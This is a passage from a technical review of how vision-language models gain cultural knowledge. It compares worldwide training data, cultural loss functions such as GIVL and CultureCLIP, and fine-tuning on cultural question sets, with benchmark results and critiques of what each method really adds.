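The first two rows are the fairest test of diversity because the amount of training is the same in both. Worldwide data raised landmark accuracy by 13 points, a far larger gain than in Google's experiment, but didn't improve the recognition of household items.

Landmarks may benefit most from diverse data because they have Wikipedia articles and proper names that people put in captions. Few people photograph their stove and post the picture with a caption, so training data can cover many more countries and still include very few kitchens in poor homes.

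The third row shows that diversity needn't reduce the ImageNet score. With 29 billion examples, the model was trained on as many English pairs as before, plus pairs from the rest of the world, and its score rose from 80.4% to 81.3%. A smaller model's score fell by 0.7 points under the same conditions. The drop that Pouget and colleagues observed therefore seems to depend partly on the size of the model and the length of training.

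None of these experiments changed the loss, so we can't tell from them whether an encoder would have learned more from the same data with a different loss. They do show that an encoder can learn thousands of names and regional appearances from data alone. That covers a good part of recognition, but the experiments didn't test whether a model can interpret what it recognizes or respond suitably.

### How far have general-purpose models come?

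Most people encounter vision-language models as generative chatbots. These models' scores on cultural tests have risen, but the tests have changed along with the models, so progress is hard to measure.

When CVQA appeared in 2024, open generative models mostly scored no more than 50% on its four-option questions, and they did worse in languages such as Breton and Javanese. A year later, Meta's worldwide encoder scored 61.5% on the English versions and 57.4% on the local-language ones. SigLIP 2, a Google encoder whose data are 90% English, scored 58.5% and 49.0%. The gap between English and local languages was 4.1 points for Meta's encoder, compared with 9.5 for SigLIP 2, but the two differ in more than their data.

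*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) notes that GPT-4V, a leading model in 2024, scored between 43% and 72% on CulturalVQA depending on the country, with Ethiopia far behind.

Models still have plenty of room to improve on newer tests. WorldVQA tests whether models can identify things ranging from famous landmarks to obscure cultural artefacts. Gemini 3 Pro led with 47.4%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 36.8% and GPT-5.2 with 28%, according to The Decoder's *best multimodal models still cant crack 50 percent*. In *Pothen* (2026), a test about the origins of cultural objects, nine mostly smaller models got 42% of the recorded facts right. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better on both.

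*MInfoVisQA* (2026) compares the newest models on a multilingual test of information-rich images. It shows that their accuracy still varies across languages, though it doesn't measure cultural knowledge. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall accuracy, at 81.9%. When the image, question and answer were all in the same language, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4% across languages. But Gemini's best and worst languages differed by 7.8 points, and Kimi's by 20.3. In Telugu, Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%.

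A low score in a particular language doesn't always mean that a model lacks cultural knowledge. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) asked spoken questions about pictures in African languages, and open-weight models scored near zero when they had to produce their own answers. Most of them could barely identify or transcribe the languages, so they had little chance to use any cultural knowledge they had.

### Why the rise can't be credited to diversity

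A developer may change the images, text, model size, training length and fine-tuning from one commercial model to the next. If the new model does better on a test about Ethiopian food, any of these changes could be the reason. The developer may also have trained on web pages that contain the test's images. Wang and colleagues took the images used in a set of more than 90 common tests out of their training data, but outsiders can't check whether other companies do the same.

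On WorldVQA, even the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Google's vast collection of images may be the reason, but Google could also have gotten these scores by putting more effort into training its models to name things.

Better results could also come from text. Generative models contain a language model trained on text about festivals and dishes that may not appear in their training images. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on cultural concepts first by name and then by picture. Accuracy was about 8 to 28 points lower with pictures, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. It recognised only 41.0% of the concepts it could describe correctly by name. More text about Ethiopian food could therefore raise a model's score on many questions without any new photographs.

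Settling the matter would require training two generative models that differ only in the diversity of their images. Wang and colleagues came close when they built versions of PaliGemma, a generative model from Google, around encoders trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. In one set-up, average scores were 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9, so more data brought no consistent gain. But the tasks covered general understanding, reading text, several languages and satellite images, so they might not have revealed a cultural benefit.

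Later training may also dilute what a model learned from diverse data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from datasets for training text-only models. They found cultural content in 65% of a multilingual web collection, 12% of a popular instruction-tuning set and less than 1% of a set for training reasoning. The comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat, because they labelled entire web documents but only the prompts in the later sets, and a long document is more likely to mention a place or a holiday. Some decline is still to be expected, since mathematics and code contain little cultural content.

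Sahu and colleagues then tried to reverse the decline by fine-tuning a small model on only the cultural samples from an instruction set. Accuracy on a test of social norms rose by just 0.2 points, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 5 points. Keeping the whole set and adding labels for details such as location, subject and type of cultural content raised accuracy on norms by 8 points, but accuracy on everyday facts fell by 1 point.

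### What the web leaves out

Captioned images on the web cover the world unevenly. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined captions for 20 ordinary things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, in three large public datasets. Among English captions that indicated a location, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share of the captions correlated strongly (0.82) with the size of its economy.

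More than half of the captions didn't indicate a location, so the true distribution could differ. Basu and colleagues also found that South America's share was 26.4% in Spanish captions. This is a good argument for keeping all languages as a simple way to improve the distribution, and it fits Meta's results.

However, more images of a country don't guarantee more variety. One of the datasets has more images of Norway than of Mexico, but the Norwegian images are less diverse, consisting largely of mountains, scenic views and bridges. A model could train on many such images without learning about Norwegian customs, such as what people eat at Christmas. Across countries, the correlation between the number of images and their visual diversity was only 0.54.

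An image dataset can include an object without naming it properly. Dollar Street, for example, files clay pots and cooler boxes under "refrigerator", and a straw mat from Malawi under "bed". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) relabels Dollar Street's photographs by what people use each object for. On average, GPT-4o judged that the original label didn't match the object in about 38% of the photographs.

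The researchers then took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their new labels, such as the calabash (a container made from a gourd), and looked for them in the category lists of seven widely used datasets. They couldn't find 34 of the objects in any list, and they found 33 more in only one. Some may have been listed under another name, and encoders like CLIP learn from free-form captions instead of fixed categories, so a missing category doesn't prove that an encoder's training data had no images of the object. Still, collecting diverse images achieves less if nobody records what they show. Dollar Street was one of the seven datasets, and its list had only 5 of the 100 objects, even though all 100 came from its own photographs.

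Rewording a query can recover some of what is lost. When Nwatu and colleagues searched with CLIP for "an object that provides heat for cooking food" instead of "stove", the gap in retrieval between richer and poorer homes fell by a median of 6 points. CLIP could evidently connect some unfamiliar stoves with cooking. But the descriptions retrieved fewer correct images overall, partly because CLIP tends to respond to single nouns, so that a search for an object that cleans dishes returned pictures of dishes.

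Norms are even harder to learn from photographs. People photograph what they do but seldom what they avoid, and their captions rarely state a rule that everyone around them already knows. Developers can commission examples that state these rules, but then they are deciding what to teach instead of gathering whatever data exists.

Even a dataset that samples the web reflects someone's decisions about what to include. Meta's method drops captions that mention nothing on its lists, so what counts as a concept depends on what Wikipedia's editors and WordNet's compilers have recorded in each language. Wang and colleagues gave Maori, Bengali and five other languages 1% of the training examples each, though Bengali has far more speakers than Maori. Maori started at 0.001%, so this repeated each Maori pair about a thousand times as often without adding new ones. The contrastive loss doesn't determine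 these shares, and a developer could just as reasonably set them by population, by number of speakers or by how badly the model does in each language.

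## Can culture be written into the loss itself?

The experiments described so far changed the images and captions but kept the loss. A few researchers have instead changed the loss so that its value depends on how two cultural concepts are related. The first did so in 2023, two years before Manea and Libovický wrote that no such objective existed. The new methods help, but part of each reported gain comes from new data, an unusual test format or a fine-tuning setting rather than the new loss.

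### GIVL: same category or mere look-alike?

GIVL is a fairly small model (112 million parameters) from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed two training tasks for it, each based on a different observation. The first is that things from different cultures can look different but belong to the same category, like Christmas and Chinese New Year, which are both festivals. The second is that unrelated things can look alike, like a round red Chinese paper cutting and a red frisbee.

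Each training example contains a caption $c$, a background text $k$, the names $t$ of the objects a detector found in the image, and a set of vectors $v$, one for each object. Most background texts come from the Wikipedia section where the image appears. The model trains on two standard tasks, filling in hidden words and deciding whether the caption and object names belong to the image, and GIVL adds two more.

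In Image-Knowledge Matching, the model classifies the background text as describing what the image shows, something unrelated, or something different from the same category. If the image shows Chinese paper cuttings and the text is about Jewish paper cuttings, the text belongs to the third class, because both are art.

In Image Edit Checking, the model decides whether the image has been altered. In half of the examples, the training program replaces the main object's vector with that of a look-alike from an unrelated category. For instance, it swaps the paper cutting for a frisbee and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

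Both losses are the average negative log-probability of the right class over the training set $D$:

$$L_{IKM} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i^{k} \mid c_i, k_i, t_i, v_i) \qquad L_{IEC} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i^{v} \mid c_i, k_i, t_i, v_i)$$

Here $y^k$ is the class of the background text and $y^v$ indicates whether the image is intact. The total loss is the unweighted sum of these two losses and the two standard ones.

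Suppose the model is given the Chinese paper cuttings with the text about Jewish ones, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "right text", 0.3 to "same category" and 0.1 to "unrelated". The correct label is "same category", so the loss is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. If that probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. An ordinary matching task has one label for all wrong texts, so it would treat a text about Jewish paper cuttings the same as one about bicycles.

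A program assigns the categories automatically. It looks up the caption's main noun phrase in Wikipedia and uses the main noun phrase of the article's first sentence as the category, so the category for *torii* is "traditional Japanese gate". To find a wrong text from the same category, the program draws 200 other concepts at random and picks the one whose category name is closest in meaning.

This procedure never checks whether two concepts come from different cultures, so two breeds of dog would qualify as well as two traditions of paper cutting. The "same category" label therefore expresses a cultural relation only when the collection happens to supply one. Wikipedia's images come from all over the world, so such pairs are often available, but GIVL is still a borderline case of an explicit cultural objective.

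### What the two objectives added

Yin and colleagues trained a comparison model, VinVL*, on the same images and texts for the same 500,000 steps, but with only the two standard tasks. They also trained versions with one new task each, and a version whose Image-Knowledge Matching had only two classes, right and wrong. These are their accuracies on Dollar Street, on MaRVL translated into English, and on GD-VCR, a set of multiple-choice questions about scenes from different regions:

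| Training tasks | Dollar Street | MaRVL | GD-VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only (VinVL*) | 1.21% | 69.66% | 69.07% |
| Plus Image-Knowledge Matching | 12.96% | 68.58% | 69.89% |
| Plus Image Edit Checking | 21.37% | 72.11% | 69.56% |
| Plus both, but only two classes of text | 20.35% | 70.26% | 69.56% |
| Plus both (GIVL) | 27.25% | 72.50% | 70.32% |

VinVL* scored little better than chance on Dollar Street, which makes the jump there look enormous. The test has 127 classes, so random guessing would score 0.79%, and VinVL* scored only 1.77% even on Western photographs. Since it couldn't recognise household goods in Western homes, the problem was probably the format of the test rather than a lack of cultural knowledge.

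That format does suit GIVL. For each photograph, the researchers built 127 inputs, each with a class name and a background text about the class, and chose the class name with the highest matching score. GIVL had been trained to compare background texts with images. VinVL* had no training task that scored this comparison, and the original VinVL, which got 1.29%, had trained without such texts. The format can't explain all of GIVL's advantage, though, because the version with only Image Edit Checking wasn't trained to match background texts either and still reached 21.37%.

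The gain was also larger on Western photographs (30 points) than on non-Western ones (25 points), so the new tasks widened the regional gap on this test. They seem to have made GIVL better at recognising objects from any region without training on the test's labels.

The other two tests are better evidence because the researchers first fine-tuned all models on related examples, so each had a chance to learn the format. The gains were 2.84 points on MaRVL and 1.25 on GD-VCR. On GD-VCR, the accuracy gap between Western and non-Western scenes shrank from 8.46 to 6.14 points, as accuracy rose by about 2 points on non-Western scenes and fell by about 0.4 on Western ones. With a million training steps, the gap shrank further, to 4.97 points. Scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

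Image Edit Checking trains a model to notice when an object doesn't fit its surroundings. It has less to do with culture than Image-Knowledge Matching, but it produced most of the gains on Dollar Street and MaRVL. Image-Knowledge Matching on its own lowered the MaRVL score by a point.

Comparing two classes of text with three is the fairest test of the cultural part, since the third class teaches the model that Chinese and Jewish paper cuttings are related. Adding it raised accuracy by 6.9 points on Dollar Street, 2.2 on MaRVL and 0.8 on GD-VCR. On a fourth test, matching Wikipedia images with text, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Yin and colleagues give one score per model and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

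### CultureCLIP: pairs of look-alikes

GIVL's design is now dated, since most later work starts from a pretrained encoder like CLIP. The wrong captions in CLIP's contrastive loss come from a random batch, so nearly all of them are obviously wrong. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) shows how quickly a model stops learning from such a loss. It fine-tuned a strong encoder in batches of 128, and the loss fell below 0.00001 within the first few dozen steps, long before the model could tell similar captions apart.

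One remedy is to add hard negatives, wrong captions that closely resemble the right one. *CultureCLIP* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses hard negatives that differ from the right caption in cultural meaning. CLIP can recognize an elderly Chinese deity in a picture, but it often confuses Yuelao, the god of love and marriage, with Taishang Laojun, a Daoist patriarch. People tell them apart by Yuelao's red thread, which stands for love, and Taishang Laojun's alchemy furnace, which stands for immortality.

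To train on such pairs, the researchers built a dataset called CulTwin, almost entirely with other models:

1. They collected concepts in eight categories, such as clothing and festivals, from 229 countries. Some came from Wikipedia, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL proposed others.
2. Qwen2.5-VL named a twin for each concept, meaning something that looks similar but is culturally different, and wrote captions that mention the telling details.
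3. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 made a picture for each caption.
4. Qwen2.5-VL scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for realism, match with the concept and cultural accuracy. Of 99,996 pairs, 73,823 passed.

Each half of a pair consists of an image $I$, a caption $T$ and a concept name $C$. Plus and minus signs mark the two halves. For matching images to captions, the loss is

$$L_{neg}(I, T^+, T^-) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,\,T_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s(I_i,\,T_k^+)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{s(I_i,\,T_m^-)/\tau}}$$

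This is CLIP's loss with an extra sum over the twins' captions in the denominator. The caption loss adds the usual term for matching captions to images, then repeats the whole calculation with the roles swapped, so that Taishang Laojun's image and caption are the correct pair and Yuelao's caption is the hard negative. The concept loss does the same with names in place of captions. The total loss is the weighted sum $\lambda_c L_{concept} + \lambda_t L_{caption}$.

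For example, a batch might contain pictures of Yuelao, a noodle soup and a dog. With $\tau = 0.1$ and made-up similarities, the Yuelao picture scores 0.30 with its own caption, 0.10 with the soup's and 0.00 with the dog's. Without twins, the right caption gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3 + e^1 + e^0)$, or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. For simplicity, this example adds only Yuelao's twin, the caption for Taishang Laojun, and not those of the soup and the dog. With a similarity of 0.32, the twin lowers the probability to 0.42 and raises the loss to 0.88.

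The model can reduce this loss only by separating the two gods. If training raises the similarity to Yuelao's caption to 0.40 and lowers the similarity to Taishang Laojun's to 0.20, the loss falls to 0.19. To do that across many pictures, the encoder has to represent the red thread and the furnace.

The cultural content lies in the choice of twins, since no symbol in the formula stands for a culture. Qwen2.5-VL chose the twins according to a loose instruction. The example in its prompt pairs the *erhu*, a two-stringed fiddle, with the *guzheng*, a large zither. Both are Chinese, and they don't look much alike. "Culturally different" here means that two things have different meanings, though they may well come from the same country.

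The pictures raise a similar concern. Three experts with doctoral-level training scored a sample that had passed the filter. Their average scores for cultural accuracy were 2.9 out of 5 for both art and architecture, while Qwen2.5-VL's were 4.1 and 4.0. On daily life, the experts and the model agreed closely. A model trained with a loss that separates twins will also learn any mistakes the generator made in drawing them.

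### How much of CultureCLIP's gain comes from the loss?

Huang and colleagues report that their method improves on CLIP by 5.49 points in recognising cultural concepts. They measured this on GlobalRG, a two-part test set from *From Local Concepts to Universals* (Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues, 2024). In the original version of the grounding part, a model draws a box around a local object, such as a *molinillo*, a Mexican whisk. In the retrieval part, it searches for pictures of things every culture has, such as breakfast or weddings.

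CLIP can't draw boxes, so Huang and colleagues turned both parts into multiple choice. For grounding, the model chooses among four statements of what the picture shows in a given country. For retrieval, it chooses the country. They also used CROPE, a test on culture-specific concepts, as a choice between two names. A selection of their results separates the data from the objective:

| Training on CulTwin | GlobalRG grounding | GlobalRG retrieval | CROPE |
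|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 63.98% | 78.22% | 74.69% |
| Captions, no hard negatives | 66.95% | 77.43% | 79.19% |
| Captions and concepts equally, no hard negatives | 67.29% | 77.27% | 79.25% |
| Full loss, equal weights | 67.12% | 78.25% | 78.60% |
| Full loss, 0.7 on captions | 65.93% | 78.80% | 79.37% |
| Full loss, 0.7 on concepts | 69.47% | 78.60% | 78.84% |

The second row uses the new data with CLIP's ordinary loss. The data account for 2.97 of the 5.49 points gained on grounding, and the objective accounts for the other 2.52. On CROPE, the data account for the entire gain, and all ten versions of the loss that Huang and colleagues tried scored between 78.6% and 79.4%.

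Even the 2.52-point gain is uncertain. It appeared with only one of the three weightings of the full loss, while the other two did about as well as the ordinary loss or slightly worse. At equal weights, removing the hard negatives made no difference to grounding. Doubling the LoRA rank from 4 to 8 had a larger effect than changing the loss, lowering the best score from 69.47% to 65.29%. The grounding set has only 591 images, so 2.52 points is about 15 images, and a single score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

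The hard negatives look somewhat more useful on retrieval, where all three versions of the full loss beat the versions without them by roughly a point. But training on the same data with the ordinary loss had lowered the score below CLIP's, so the hard negatives mostly made up for that drop.

A much larger difference reported in *CultureCLIP* is probably misleading. CLIP++, which was trained on the captions without hard negatives, fell to 46.05% on grounding. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that naive fine-tuning fails without hard negatives or concepts. But the version in the second row of the table was also trained on the captions without hard negatives, and it scored 66.95%.

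CLIP++ likely collapsed because it was trained without LoRA. Huang and colleagues write that it used LoRA, but its scores nearly match those of a run that didn't. That run got 46.95% on grounding, and its scores on retrieval (49.98%) and CROPE (73.62%) are the same as CLIP++'s to the second decimal. If CLIP++ did train without LoRA, it collapsed because fine-tuning on 100,000 synthetic pairs overwrote all of CLIP's weights. CLIP++ also got much worse at matching ordinary photographs with their captions, falling from 65.4% to 28.8% on one test and from 89.0% to 50.8% on another, which fits general forgetting better than a specific problem with look-alikes.

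*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) questions purpose-made hard negatives more generally. Generating them with a language model is expensive and sometimes goes wrong, and generating matching images is far more expensive. The paper proposes concept-centred training instead. This fits CultureCLIP's grounding results, where the version that relied most on concept names did best, though the evidence is thin.

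### A loss term made of country descriptions

A less well-known experiment on household objects separates data from objective most cleanly. In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who has photographs only from Europe but wants a model that works elsewhere. They froze CLIP's weights and trained a soft prompt, a few vectors that replace words like "a photo of a" before a class name such as "stove".

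Training this prompt on European photographs tends to tie "stove" to European stoves. To counteract this, the researchers had GPT-3 list how each object looks in each of 49 countries outside Europe. They turned the descriptions into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and averaged them over the countries. The loss is then

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{c=1}^{N_c}\cos(w_c, k_c)\right)$$

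The first term is the ordinary loss for classifying the European photographs. In the second, $w_c$ is the learned vector for class $c$, $k_c$ is the average description from the other countries, and $N_c$ is the number of classes. If every learned vector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its description, the bracket would equal 0.2, and with $\lambda = 4$ the second term would add 0.8 to the loss.

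An existing method called KgCoOp has a term of the same form, but pulls each learned vector towards CLIP's own vector for "a photo of a stove". Comparing the two shows what the geographic content adds to the mathematical form. These are accuracies on Dollar Street with the larger of two encoders, averaged over three runs:

| Added term | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 53.9% | 61.5% | 68.6% |
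| Pull towards the plain class name | 73.1% | 54.4% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Pull towards country descriptions | 73.6% | 57.2% | 63.8% | 70.3% |

In Africa, the form alone added 0.5 points and the geographic content another 2.8. Accuracy in Europe didn't fall. The new term also beat an ordinary soft prompt trained on 12 photographs of each object from the three other regions, 1,140 in total, so an objective can replace some images.

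The loss term can't replace information, however, since the descriptions come from what GPT-3 learned from text. Buettner and colleagues also put the same descriptions and country names directly into CLIP's prompts, without further training, and accuracy in Africa rose from 46.9% to 50.8%. The loss term is therefore one of several ways to use that knowledge.

Averaging is also a limitation because it yields a single vector for "stove" that suits many countries moderately well. This helps a model recognise stoves but not tell a Japanese custom from a Turkish one. The descriptions may also contain stereotypes. GPT-3's descriptions of homes mentioned mud mostly for African countries and balconies for Europe and Asia.

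### Cultural losses outside vision-language models

Image generators offer the most natural hard negatives, because they produce the stereotyped pictures themselves. For *SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024), people from China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria gathered 150 to 200 captioned images per country. *SCoFT* then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a contrastive loss that pulls its pictures towards these images and pushes them away from what the original model draws for the same scene. Fifty-one participants from the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the model, with 1 as the best. For cultural representation, the original model's average rank was 3.07. Fine-tuning without the contrastive loss brought it to 2.35, and adding that loss brought it to 1.84. The fine-tuned versions all used the same images, so the last improvement came from the objective. India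 was the only country where the version without the contrastive loss ranked first.

For language models without images, *CALM* (2026) comes closest to what Manea and Libovický propose. Its contrastive loss pulls together the representations of similar texts from the same culture and pushes apart those of texts from different cultures. Unlike GIVL and CultureCLIP, it uses culture itself as a label. The risk is that it also separates texts with no cultural difference. If one batch contains a Japanese and a Turkish text on how to boil an egg, the loss pushes them apart. Such a loss conflicts directly with language neutrality, and a developer who wanted both would need to know which topics are cultural.

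Other recent work improves cultural competence without a new loss. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) trains a model on selected data from a region, then merges it with the original. In Southeast Asia, this raised measures of cultural relevance by 5–15% and kept more than 98% of performance on global tests. It worked for encoders, generative vision-language models and image generators, so a new cultural loss now has to outperform this fairly simple method.

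### Objectives that help without mentioning culture

A better general objective might improve cultural competence as a side effect. Bhatia and colleagues noticed a possible case in GlobalRG's original retrieval test. For each of 20 search words, such as "funeral" or "farming", they checked how many of the top results were relevant and how evenly those results were spread over countries and regions. TCL, an encoder trained on only 4 million images, did surprisingly well:

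| Model | Training images | Relevant, top five | Spread over countries | Spread over regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 4 million | 76.0 | 92.8 | 74.0 |
| ALBEF | 14 million | 68.0 | 92.2 | 65.8 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 72.5 | 94.0 | 66.7 |
| CoCa | 3 billion | 81.0 | 98.3 | 68.2 |

TCL has an extra loss term that keeps its representations stable under changes to the input, such as cropping a picture. Bhatia and colleagues cautiously suggest that a well-designed objective can sometimes make up for a smaller dataset. The comparison with ALBEF, which is built similarly but trained on more images, supports this. But the models also trained on different kinds of images, and with only 20 search words, a few pictures can change an average.

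Images from many countries aren't necessarily culturally varied either. Bhatia and colleagues found that pictures of breakfast from many countries still mostly showed eggs, sausages and toast, and that pictures of brides showed them in white.

A second example is Llip, an encoder that lets an image's vector vary with the caption it is compared to. According to *Modeling Caption Diversity in Contrastive Vision-Language Pretraining* (2024), a well-tuned Llip beat its baselines in every region of Dollar Street while using a smaller encoder. Its loss has no cultural term, but letting one image have several good descriptions is a sensible start for content that people interpret in several ways.

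General progress doesn't reliably benefit everyone equally, though. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that as models improved on standard tests, the accuracy gap between Dollar Street photographs from Europe and Africa grew, because accuracy rose faster on the European ones.

### Weighting the worst-served region

A developer could respond to this gap by making the loss count more wherever the model does worst. The standard technique is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. It divides the training examples into groups, here regions, and gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$. At every step, training minimises the weighted sum of the groups' losses $\ell_g$ and then updates the weights:

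$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose Europe has a loss of 0.5 and Africa a loss of 1.5, both start with a weight of 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the losses stay the same for 100 steps, Africa's weight grows to 0.73 and Europe's shrinks to 0.27. African photographs then have almost three times as much influence on the model as European ones, until their loss comes down.

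The nearest applications are in neighbouring fields. *Not Safe for All* (2026) applies this rule to the filters that block harmful requests to image generators. These filters make more mistakes with some dialects of English than with others. The paper's 12 groups each combine a dialect with a label, harmful or harmless. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of methods for training on human preferences, describes a version of DPO that gives more weight to the demographic groups it serves worst. On a test of opinions, this version narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% compared with ordinary DPO, without lowering average performance.

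Applying group DRO to vision-language models would require region labels, but Basu and colleagues found that more than half of the captions they examined gave no location. A region will also have a high loss that training cannot remove if its captions are often wrong or its images have several right interpretations, like the thumb-and-forefinger gesture. Group DRO would keep raising that region's weight without teaching the model anything.

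A region-weighted loss isn't an explicit cultural objective, because it changes how much each region's examples count but still treats each example only as a match or mismatch between image and text. Its effect is similar to raising rare languages to 1% of the data, as Wang and colleagues did, except that the weights adjust automatically.

### Does the survey's claim hold?

None of these cases falls inside Manea and Libovický's sample of multilingual models. GIVL was trained only on English text, and its training data included only the Wikipedia images with English captions, about 30% of those collected. CultureCLIP's prompts specify English descriptions, and the soft prompts of Buettner and colleagues are also in English. The survey's claim that nobody has built such an objective may well be true of its 33 models, but as a general claim it was out of date when it appeared, even if GIVL is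 excluded as borderline.

The stronger claim, that cultural diversity must always come from diverse data, is right that models need cultural information but wrong if it means that developers can only gather more pictures. Every one of these losses needs a source of cultural information. GIVL uses the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, CultureCLIP uses Qwen2.5-VL's list of twins, and Buettner and colleagues use GPT-3. An encoder that had never seen a red thread in a picture of Yuelao would not learn about it from the formula alone. But that information doesn't have to be images from the region, and how much a model learns from it can depend on the loss, as the comparisons with constant data show for GIVL, SCoFT and the country descriptions.

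When vision-language models are trained on the same data, adding a cultural objective has mostly raised scores by 1 to 3 points. In Meta's experiment, training on worldwide data raised landmark recognition by 13 points. These figures come from different tests and from models of very different sizes, so they don't show which approach is better. Cultural losses have been tried only at small scale so far, with 3.17 million images for GIVL and about 100,000 synthetic pairs for CultureCLIP. They might add less when training on billions of worldwide images, because look-alikes would appear in the same batch more often. They might also add more, because the encoder would already recognize both look-alikes in a pair.

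These losses also mainly teach recognition. They help a model name the right god or stove, but don't reward it for warning a guest about a gift. The same form of loss could teach more than that. Yerukola and colleagues built pairs that differ in exactly one meaningful detail, such as three koi against four, and these would make good hard negatives for captions like "an unlucky gift in Japan". However, they use the pairs only for testing and train their own models with the next-word loss. Good pairs also take a lot of work to make. The researchers kept 38.6% of 8,456 candidates after recruiting 212 people from 16 countries to judge them.

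## What does fine-tuning on purpose-built cultural data add?

Developers can also keep the ordinary loss and fine-tune a trained generative model on questions and answers written to teach culture. This data is easier to produce in bulk than training pairs for a cultural loss. The largest set has 22 million questions and answers, compared with about 100,000 synthetic pairs for CultureCLIP.

Picking the cultural examples out of an existing instruction set doesn't seem to be enough, though it would take less work than writing new ones. When Sahu and colleagues tried picking examples this way with a text-only model, accuracy on norms barely changed and accuracy on everyday facts fell by 0.8 points. They suggest that deliberately writing dense cultural data may work better, as it had in earlier studies.

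### How the examples are made

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, built a set called CultureVerse, which covers 19,682 concepts from 188 countries and regions:

1. GPT-4o read Wikipedia articles about each country and listed concepts in 15 categories, such as food, festivals and landmarks.
2. The researchers kept concepts that appeared at least twice in a country's articles. GPT-4o then removed those that were too general, such as steak.
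3. They searched Google Images for each concept and took five pictures, one for testing and four for training.
4. GPT-4o wrote up to three multiple-choice questions per concept.

For Peking opera, the first question is which performance the picture shows, and the second is which instrument traditionally accompanies it (the *jinghu*, a small fiddle). The third describes a theatre scene, and the model has to choose what the face paint and costume stand for. Ten annotators checked the test questions, but nobody checked the roughly 197,000 training questions on that scale.

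Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, relied less on a language model for facts. They built their dataset, CulturalGround, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in a fixed form, such as "Taj Mahal, country, India". They selected people, places, foods and other things connected with 42 countries and downloaded pictures of them from Wikimedia. Templates in 39 languages turned each fact into a question and answer, which language models reworded to sound natural. A vision-language model then removed examples whose picture didn't fit.

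This method produces many correct facts, but some have little to do with culture. The 76 types of fact include where a person was born and studied, and the Chinese entries include many railway stations and administrative districts. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover social norms, dialects and implicit values poorly.

### Large gains on one test, small gains on others

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on CultureVerse. These are the accuracies before and after:

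| Model | Recognition | Cultural knowledge | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.2% → 88.0% | 48.1% → 90.9% | 72.4% → 95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 53.1% → 89.7% | 38.5% → 92.2% | 61.4% → 96.1% |
| Phi-3-Vision 4B | 54.9% → 87.5% | 56.4% → 90.8% | 79.1% → 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 71.9% → 89.1% | 73.7% → 91.5% | 87.9% → 96.2% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 84.7% | 90.9% | 96.2% |

The regional gaps also almost disappeared. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 63.3% on the Americas and 53.8% on Asia before fine-tuning, and between 90.6% and 91.9% on every continent afterwards.

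These results are weaker than they look. Every concept in the test also appears in the training set with different pictures, so the test measures whether a model can recognise concepts it was just trained on. GPT-4o also wrote the questions in both sets, so a model may learn how GPT-4o tends to phrase right and wrong options. Before fine-tuning, the larger LLaVA did worse than the smaller one on cultural knowledge, which suggests that something other than missing knowledge held it back. Models trained on a small fraction of the data did almost as well as those trained on all of it, which would be odd if they were mainly memorising facts about 19,682 concepts.

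CVQA, a separate benchmark with human-written questions, gives a more realistic estimate of the benefit. Fine-tuning improved LLaVA-1.5 7B's results there by 7% on average, with gains for most countries. This is useful, but much smaller than the 37-point gain on CultureVerse's own recognition questions.

Nyandwi and colleagues started from a stronger position, with the Pangea-7B model. *Pangea* (2024) describes its training on 6 million multilingual examples, for which a language model had picked out culturally informative images. Their experiment therefore shows what more cultural data add to a model that has already had some. They trained it on 18 million questions from CulturalGround, mixed with 5.8 million of Pangea's original examples, and called the result CulturalPangea:

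| Test | Pangea | CulturalPangea |
|---|---|---|
| CVQA | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| MaRVL | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| ALM-Bench, questions on culture in many languages | 59.9 | 63.5 |
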